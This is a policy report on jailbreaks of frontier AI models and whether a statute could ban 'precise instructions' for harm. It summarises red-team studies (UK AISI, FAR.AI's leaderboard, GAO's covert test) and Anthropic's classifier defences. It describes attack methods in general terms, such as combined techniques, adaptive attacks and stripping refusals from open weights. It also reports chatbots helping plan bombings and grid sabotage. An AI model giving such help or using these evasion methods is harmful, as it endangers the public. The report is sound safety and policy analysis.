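# Jailbreaks of frontier AI models and the legal prohibition of precise instructions for harm

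## What a jailbreak is and what a ban would have to forbid

A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to give help that its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks can involve many kinds of requests, but governments worry mainly about help with weapons and cyberattacks. The models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text themselves, such as answers to questions or computer code. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are products of this type. The companies that offer these models, called providers, prohibit harmful uses and enforce the prohibition with technical safeguards. Because testers keep finding ways around those safeguards, one possible response is a statute making it unlawful for a provider to let its model give out workable instructions for an attack. It is hard to define exactly what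 such a statute would have to forbid, first because of how models learn to refuse.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first and most computing-intensive stage of its development, when it learns patterns from an enormous body of text. That text can include chemistry textbooks, papers on viruses and discussions of software flaws. Developers can filter out dangerous material beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but also costly and prone to error, partly because whether a text is harmful depends on its context. Developers therefore rely mostly on a later stage of development to make a model decline harmful requests.

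In that later stage, developers typically have people rate the model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters approve. Refusal training is part of this stage. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional method, in which the model learns either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. This works well against openly malicious requests but less well when the wording hides the intent, since the model usually has little else to go by. The researchers gave o3, a model OpenAI had trained in this way, two requests for the same technical information, one neutral in tone and the other slightly more suggestive of harm. The model answered the neutral request in full and refused the other, although the answer would have been equally useful to a wrongdoer in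 both cases.

Much technical knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two medical examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. In computer security, the same scan for flaws in a company's code can help the company repair them or help an intruder break in. For the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from harmful cases by who is doing the work and under what authorization, but the text of a request does not reliably show either.

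OpenAI responded by changing what it rewards in training. For GPT-5, it used a method that Yuan and colleagues call safe completion, which gives each answer to a safety-related request two scores between 0 and 1: *s* for how well it keeps to the safety policy, and *h* for how helpful it is. The reward is the product, *h* × *s*. An answer that severely violates the policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a safe but useless answer gets little. The model can still score well on a risky question if it explains the matter in general terms, or if it declines and offers a harmless alternative. OpenAI compared two of its own models that differed only in their safety training, and found that the new method made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety on openly malicious requests about the same.

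The change matters for the legal question because it shifts attention from what the user wanted to what the answer contains, as a ban on output would. Models' responses still depend on how a request is worded, however. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) held the underlying task fixed and varied the intent expressed in the request. It found that some models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across matched versions of the same task, sometimes responding differently after a minor paraphrase.

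### What a provider adds around a hosted model

Refusal training changes the model itself. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and because every request and answer passes through those servers, the provider can add further safeguards.

The most important of these is the classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company builds one. Its staff write plain-language rules about what to allow and block, generate artificial examples from the rules, and train the classifier on the examples. Under such rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly.

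A classifier may let a harmful request through (a false negative) or stop a harmless one (a false positive), and a provider that wants fewer errors of one kind generally has to accept more of the other. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block a wide band of requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In biology it blocked almost everything and sent the blocked requests to a less capable model. In August the company rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and, by its own measurements, cut these diversions by about 85%. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the classifier after the change. A provider that hosts its model can loosen or tighten the limits on what the model will help with after release, for all users at once.

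Providers also limit who gets access. Claude Mythos 5 is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Providers also search their records for patterns of misuse and close the accounts of the people responsible. Bengio and colleagues count this monitoring among the standard measures, but they caution that some forms of misuse are hard to detect and that strict enforcement can hinder useful safety research.

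No single layer has to be perfect, as long as an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Engineers call this defence in depth. It also means that a hosted model's safeguards are a changing set of parts, some invisible to the user, and that the same request may succeed one day and fail the next.

### A single bad answer and a reusable technique

Harmful answers and jailbreaks can each occur without the other. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has seen models answer some malicious requests directly because the safeguards did not cover them. A jailbreak may also succeed and yield nothing dangerous. If a classifier blocks a wide range of harmless requests as a precaution, a user who tricks it may get only something the provider would have been willing to allow. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak,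 which unlocks one specific kind of harmful help, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful help.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a risk area, such as biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term in much the same sense and states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

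The distinction matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone who gets one forbidden answer by luck still faces working safeguards at the next question, and again when the plan needs repair. Someone with a universal jailbreak can keep getting answers. An expert may need hours to develop the technique, but others may then be able to copy it without the same skill. For these reasons, breadth is one of four criteria in a draft severity scale that Anthropic published in 2026. The others are how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

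Even a universal jailbreak does not prove that a model's answers would help someone cause harm. Testers normally record whether the model complied with a forbidden request. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, since it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Providers and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and this had practical consequences in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon reported a method of getting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of the report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify its users' nationality in real time. It then tested older and weaker models, found that they could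 identify the same vulnerabilities, and classed the bypass as minor. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder reading, but there was a real disagreement about what had happened. Courts would face the same disagreement under a statute that treated "a jailbreak" as one kind of event.

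### Models that anyone can run

The safeguards around a hosted model all depend on a provider that stands between the user and the model, and an open-weight model has no such provider. Its developer publishes its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter the model.

Releasing a model's weights removes most of the safeguards described earlier. A user can run the model without its classifier, and the developer has no account to close and no record of requests to search. The released model keeps its refusal training, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can strip it out cheaply. The developer also cannot fix a weakness in copies that other people already hold. A person with such a copy may not need a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, since they can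 change the model instead of looking for a prompt that gets past its refusals.

Any remaining protection has to be in the weights before release. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a model cannot easily provide information it never learned. Bengio and colleagues think this can make open-weight models more resistant to tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute considers it unclear how well the method works in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveyed the documentation of open-weight models and found few details about safeguards and no mention of training designed to resist tampering. Developers may have used safeguards they did not document, but the missing documentation leaves outsiders, including regulators, with little to check.

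A law can require the provider of a hosted model to watch for new jailbreaks and respond to them. The developer of an open-weight model can take precautions only before publication, and a duty to prevent harmful output after that would require control the developer no longer has.

### The argument for a ban

One phrase for the output that a law might target already exists. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, declined to sign as governor, referred to a model "providing precise instructions" for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill used the words to define a kind of catastrophic harm, and it did not prohibit the instructions as such. A direct prohibition would go further and make the output unlawful whether or not an attack followed. The case for it runs as follows:

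1. People can jailbreak deployed models.
2. The answers they obtain can contain precise instructions for serious harm.
3. Such instructions add to what a wrongdoer could do anyway.
4. A law can define the output that it forbids.
5. A provider can comply with that law.

If all five premises hold, a legislature can forbid this output with some chance of preventing harm. But each premise depends on a definition, and a definition that makes one premise easy to prove can make another false.

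How strongly jailbreaks support a ban depends on what counts as a jailbreak. If the term covers any bypass of a deployed model's safeguards, even one that yields only harmless material, jailbreaks are easy to demonstrate but give little reason for a ban. Evidence of universal jailbreaks of well-defended systems has to meet a higher standard, but it makes a stronger case. "Precise" also needs a definition, because a long, confident and detailed answer can be wrong, and a correct one can leave out practical knowledge that a beginner lacks. A test that records only whether the model is willing to answer does not detect either flaw.

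The help a model adds beyond what a person could do without it is usually called uplift. Its size depends on the baseline, meaning the tools and information the person is assumed to have already. Instructions that seem very helpful to someone with no other resources may seem to add almost nothing for someone with a search engine, a library and several other models.

The prohibition is hard to draft because information about harm often has a dual use. The same paragraph about a software flaw may reach someone who wants to exploit it and someone employed to repair it. A law based only on the text would treat both answers alike and might forbid work that defenders need. A law based on the user's intent would depend on something the provider often cannot see. Legislators might also exempt information that is publicly available elsewhere, but then someone would have to decide how hard information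 can be to find and still count as public.

What a provider must do to comply depends on the duty the law imposes. A provider can satisfy a duty of reasonable care by taking sensible precautions, even if an occasional harmful answer gets through. A duty to ensure that no forbidden answer ever appears would require a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic, which sells AI models and has good reason to want one like this, considers it "probably impossible" to build.

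## The evidence that deployed models can be jailbroken

The argument for a ban starts from the premise that people can jailbreak deployed models. Testers can check this directly by trying to get forbidden help from a publicly available model and recording whether they succeed and how much effort it takes. Government bodies, AI companies and independent researchers have all done this, and most of them succeeded. Their tests differed in design, which affects what each one shows about the safeguards. Some let experts try to jailbreak one system for as long as it took, others ran more than a thousand prepared jailbreaks on several models, and US government investigators posed as ordinary users to plan an attack.

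### Government and company tests up to 2025

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute shared results from the first evaluation it had run jointly with its British counterpart, which tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under attempted jailbreaks, the model gave "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The institute considered this consistent with earlier research on such weaknesses.

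In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with little resistance when Anthropic's testers asked them to plan terrorist attacks or design biological weapons. OpenAI found Claude more prone than its own models to certain jailbreaks. Both companies cautioned that these artificial stress tests may not reflect how the models behave in ordinary use.

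The UK AI Security Institute has a longer record. Its December 2025 trends report draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, though it does not specify how many of them had their safeguards attacked. In these tests, staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that violate the provider's policies. They found a universal jailbreak every time, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

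Jailbreaking took more effort by the end of those two years. The UK AI Security Institute attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later one required a new technique and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

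This comparison covers one unnamed model at each date, in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it shows what a determined provider can achieve, not the industry average. Elsewhere the institute saw much less progress. Some systems from the same period could be jailbroken with basic techniques that anyone can find, and a model that resisted requests about biology was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. When the institute compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

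Chatbots sometimes give harmful answers without a jailbreak. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys who were planning school shootings, assassinations or bombings. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses. The rate across all ten was about 75%, but it varied widely between chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. These figures measure how readily a chatbot helps someone who simply asks, mostly with targets and types of weapon. They are weak evidence of how hard it is to defeat a working safeguard.

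### The same attacks on several models

The UK institute's report covers models released up to October 2025 and does not name the ones it compares. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, tested seven hosted models and named them. It ran one set of attacks against the leading models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It also tested three of their predecessors.

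*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI built the attacks. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities, and combined them automatically. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random. One experienced red-teamer (a specialist who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) then put together another 500, choosing techniques that tend to work in practice.

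The researchers tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests sought specific technical content with little or no legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim more openly. Because running every attack on every request would have cost too much, they tried each attack first on 8 requests per domain, then on 24 others if it worked on at least half, and on all 72 if it again worked on at least half. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak for a given model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests, or 54 of the 72.

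| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one of the five domains, meaning that they worked across the whole domain. Skill made a great difference where the safeguards were already weak. More than three-quarters of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, although the red-teamer had not tailored them to any particular model. Most of the successful random attacks were universal in only one domain, while many of the expert ones were universal in three or more. On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none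 of the expert attacks was universal in any domain.

The older models showed the same split between companies. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, but it found many for both Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. With expert guidance, it found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains it found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. A company can evidently strengthen its safeguards in one domain while leaving others open to jailbreaks.

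The $58 and $278 figures are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, but has to be sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that passes. This estimate also adjusts for near-duplicates, because several versions of one trick are little more than a single discovery. It puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain.

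The choice of measure can reverse a finding. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at an average cost of $24. But the estimate for a careful attacker puts cyber at $206, the most expensive of the four domains where the random search succeeded. Both measures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

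The announcement also states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The full report does not support this, because its random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. However, the search may have missed some because FAR.AI used automated graders. When its staff checked the graders against 600 responses labelled by people, the graders rarely counted a failure as a success (2.3% of the time), but they missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If they missed a third of the successes evenly across requests, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses cannot have been that even, since the graders did identify ten such attacks on Grok 4.3. Still, the biology counts are probably the least reliable in the study, and they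 are more likely to be too low than too high.

### What it means to find nothing

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that successful attacks of this type are rare, but they don't prove that nobody can jailbreak these models. Let *p* be the share of all attacks of this type that would pass FAR.AI's test for a universal jailbreak. The chance that 1,000 random attacks include none that would pass is (1 − *p*)^1000. If *p* were 1%, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000, so a share that high is very unlikely. If *p* were 0.3%, the chance would be about 5%, so a search could still miss them all.

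Timm and colleagues report their uncertainty with a standard 95% Wilson score interval. With no successes in *n* attempts, its upper limit is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For *n* = 1,000, this is 3.84 / 1,003.84, or about 0.38%. The search is therefore consistent with anything from no working attacks to nearly 4 in every 1,000. If the sample fairly represents the more than 100 million valid combinations, several hundred thousand of them could still work.

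FAR.AI's minimum of about $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for the two models rests on the same reasoning. Since nobody found one, the figure is roughly what an attacker would spend if working attacks were as common as the failed search still allows, not a measured price. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many attacks without success, the minimum would have been about ten times higher, although the safeguards would have been no stronger. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. Its claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold is still roughly right, because the minimum is 69 to 139 times the careful attacker's costs on Grok 4.5.

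The same calculation cannot be done for the 500 expert attacks, because the red-teamer chose them rather than drawing them at random. Their failure is a different kind of evidence. The red-teamer knew which techniques usually work and had great success with them on two other models, but failed with these two.

The main limit of FAR.AI's study is that it used only attacks fixed in advance. It left out adaptive attacks, which send a request, observe how the model responds and adjust the next attempt. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress, but repeating such a search for hundreds of requests and many attacks would have been prohibitively expensive. An attacker who wants one jailbreak for one model does not face that expense. The UK institute's experts could use adaptive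 methods, and they developed a new technique when the public ones no longer sufficed. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A model can withstand 1,500 prepared attacks and still be jailbroken by a skilled person who has a day to work on it, although neither study showed this for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The study also tested the models only in conversation, without tools that would let them act on a computer. The researchers judged whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct.

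### The covert test by the US Government Accountability Office

Results from researchers who attack models professionally may not show what other people can do. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, tested four consumer chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire. Its investigators posed as normal users and did not tell the companies. The report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), is dated October 16, 2026, and GAO released it on November 18.

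GAO picked the four platforms from survey and web traffic data and wrote two scenarios: a bombing that would kill many people, and sabotage of the power grid to damage the economy. It then assigned two platforms to each scenario at random, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes, and tested each platform once. The models were the consumer versions of that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 series. GAO did not disclose its prompts or which platform produced which plan.

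All four platforms resisted to some degree, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got around these measures and had usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours of testing. The plans covered details such as location and method, and most also suggested a time. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

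GAO did more than most testers to check whether the answers would work. Its staff did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts. Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had looked at one of the bomb designs and confirmed that it would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). In an interview quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Walsh said experts had also confirmed that the planned attacks on the grid would have had an effect.

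GAO judged the plans "largely viable", but they contained errors. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event, some maps were inaccurate, and some answers did not account for physical barriers. Walsh said that the two platforms assigned to the bombing had produced no fabrications, while the two assigned to the grid had made some mistakes. For safety reasons the investigators modified some of their checks, and they did not test every instruction. GAO concluded that the information could help someone plan an attack. It did not claim that the attack would succeed, which would depend on much that a chatbot cannot supply.

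Four successes in four attempts show that someone can get past the safeguards of each of these chatbots, but the sample is too small to show how often such an attempt works. Even if the investigators had only a 47% chance of success on each platform, they would succeed on all four about one time in twenty. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

### The companies' replies

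The four companies did not deny that the investigators had obtained the material, but they disputed what it meant and said they had since improved their products.

Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had made no comparison with what a person could find without a chatbot. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would have been useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. This answer is hard to reconcile with the report's own conclusions. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that the details were "not novel" and that many were available online, but also that the platforms had completed in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months. GAO thus largely conceded Anthropic's point about the information, but it had no control group to support its claim about speed. That claim may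 well be true, since language models gather and arrange scattered facts quickly, but GAO's test does not establish it.

Anthropic also objected to ranking the platforms, because they had received different scenarios. GAO accepted this objection and agreed that its findings described a single point in time.

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. The objection is serious because the investigators assembled the plans themselves, combining the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to the additional detail in its methods section, and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack. Providing such information shows that the safeguards failed, but not how much of a finished plan came from the model. An investigator who already knows what a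 workable plan requires will ask better questions than a beginner and will notice which answers are wrong.

According to FedScoop, one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and concluded that about a third of the replies were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. Walsh answered that GAO had still got the information it wanted. Both accounts may be accurate, because a user can build a harmful plan partly from answers that look acceptable individually. In that case, a count of bad answers will understate what the user has gained.

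The other defence was that GAO had tested old products. An OpenAI spokesperson said this in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), and Google also noted that its models had since moved on. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Astra also refused the requests behind three earlier responses that OpenAI admitted had fallen short of its policies. OpenAI carried out this check itself, and GAO did not verify it. The method also favours the newer model, because GAO's investigators had adapted their requests to the older model's replies, and people faced with Astra would have adapted to Astra's. The check shows that Astra resists the old requests better, but not that it would resist requests adapted to it.

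SpaceXAI pointed out that GAO had used paid, US-based accounts, which the company treats as lower-risk than free or foreign ones, and said it had since improved every layer of its technology. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. GAO withheld its methods so that others could not copy them, but without them a company may struggle to find and fix the weakness.

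### Open-weight models

The systems that FAR.AI ranked and GAO tested are all hosted models. Users of open-weight models can remove most safeguards themselves, so testing how well these models resist jailbreaks is in some ways irrelevant. The UK AI Security Institute still timed its experts on open-weight models, and they succeeded much faster than on the best-defended hosted systems and about as fast as on the weaker hosted ones. The institute found only limited progress in defending open-weight models, even in academic work.

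FAR.AI's study also provides some incidental evidence. The researchers needed many harmful test questions, each with an outline of what a harmful answer would contain. To produce both, they used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model drafted questions in all five domains and answered each one ten times, and the researchers kept the answers that complied. They do not report how often it refused or what the jailbreak cost them, so this is not a measured success rate. But it does show that a recent open-weight model, once jailbroken, would work on such material at length. The researchers also used open-weight models to rate the questions, because proprietary models often refused.

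The safeguards of open models are much easier to remove than those of hosted models, so the risk depends on how capable open models are. In late 2025 the UK institute cited estimates that they were between four and eight months behind the best proprietary models. If that gap persists, an attacker who cannot get past the safeguards of a leading hosted model can wait less than a year for an open model with comparable capabilities.

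### Three claims about jailbreaks

People who say that AI models "can be jailbroken" may mean that some jailbreak exists, that one is easy to find, or that one works across a whole class of harmful requests. The evidence for these three claims differs in strength and in the models it covers.

The best-supported claim is that some jailbreak exists. The UK institute found one for every system whose safeguards it tested up to late 2025, GAO found them for the four consumer chatbots from spring 2026, and FAR.AI found them for Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can also be jailbroken, since FAR.AI worked with a jailbroken copy. For Claude Fable 5, the evidence is the bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026, which Anthropic classed as minor. None of these tests demonstrates a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, so its totals would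 not include a narrower one.

The money and time needed for a jailbreak depend on the model. FAR.AI estimates that a careful attacker with its software could find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $600 in every domain except biology, where the random search found none. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak one of the systems the UK institute tested, and open-weight models also took little time. GAO's investigators needed up to 12 hours per platform, which is feasible for anyone with a serious plan, but GAO did not estimate the cost and cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. FAR.AI's results suggest that prepared attacks are not a cheap way to jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these studies measured the cost of an adaptive attack.

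The claim of breadth matters most for a ban, because a person preparing an attack needs many answers. GAO's test provides no evidence on breadth, since the investigators pursued one scenario on each platform and did not try their methods on others. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks, including for biological misuse, on systems from 2024 and 2025. Among the mid-2026 models, FAR.AI found them for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber domains. Its random search found none in biology on any of the four current models, but biology was also where its graders were most likely to miss a success. A legislator who mainly fears an engineered pathogen therefore has good evidence that experts could jailbreak the 2025 models across the whole biological domain, but much weaker evidence that they could do so with the models that replaced them.

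## Why safeguards reduce harmful answers but cannot guarantee none

A legislature that orders providers to "prevent" harmful answers could mean that a model must never give one, that it may do so only rarely, or that getting one must require a great deal of time, money or skill from an attacker. Safeguards that meet one of these requirements can fail another.

No provider can prove by testing that its model will never give a harmful answer, because that claim covers every request anyone might make, and a single harmful answer disproves it. Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails and how much effort it takes to defeat. A safeguard that rarely fails may still become easy to defeat. It may stop 99.9% of the harmful requests in ordinary traffic, yet once somebody publishes a technique that reliably defeats it, the next attacker needs almost no effort. Timm and colleagues also warn that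 people who fail with one model could look for another that will help them, so one provider cannot make harmful help harder to get than it is from the least protected model capable of giving it.

### How the layers work together

Defence in depth uses several safeguards against an attacker. On a hosted model, one classifier may screen the request before it reaches the model, while another screens the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

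If three layers each missed 10% of attacks, and their misses were unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would get past all three. Real layers let more attacks through, because attackers look for wording that defeats several layers at once, and because classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how much some of the layers contribute. They took a random tenth of the prompts that outside testers had written to try to jailbreak Claude, and ran them against several versions of the model. About 16% succeeded against a version with no safety training. Refusal training lowered the figure only to 14%, but adding a classifier on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding another on answers lowered it to 0.5%. The researchers think the starting figure was so low because many testers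 had changed the meaning of the questions to get around the safeguards, so even an unprotected model did not give the harmful answer.

### The Constitutional Classifiers of 2025

The best-known results for these classifiers come from two systems. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

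Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no participant answered more than six questions, even with all of that person's reports combined. One report seemed at first to succeed, but only because a software fault let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

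The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Anthropic then built a cheaper system, limited to chemical weapons, with more rules about what to allow. The researchers tested it with automatically generated attacks, including 5,681 that used methods absent from the training data. It blocked more than 95% of these, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

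This second system was practical, but no one had spent thousands of hours attacking it. The results of the long human test apply only to the prototype, which refused nearly half of ordinary users' requests.

### The 2026 version

Further attacks showed that the 2025 design could miss harm that was recognisable only when a request and its answer were read together, because it screened them separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced that design with an exchange classifier, which checks each part of an answer against the conversation that led to it. The new classifier worked better but needed 50% more compute.

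To save money, the researchers split the work into two stages. A cheap check screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it does not refuse anything by itself. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model produces internally as it processes text. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It also tends to make different mistakes from a classifier that works on the text alone, so the two together caught more attacks than either did separately.

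Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted a technique as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
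| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version needs less than a twenty-eighth of the computing that the 2025 design needs, and about a fortieth of what the single exchange classifier needs. False refusals also fell, but by less than the 0.38 points reported in 2025 would suggest, because the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic when the researchers measured it themselves. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

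The gain in security is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours. No technique got the model to answer all eight questions. But with so few weaknesses found, chance could explain the difference. If the final version had been no better than the 2025 design, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds.

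The paid testers were not the strongest possible attackers either. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for a version of the two-stage system that lacked the probe, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort. In another Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest automated attack then known against the classifiers protecting three Claude models. The attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy on scientific tests.

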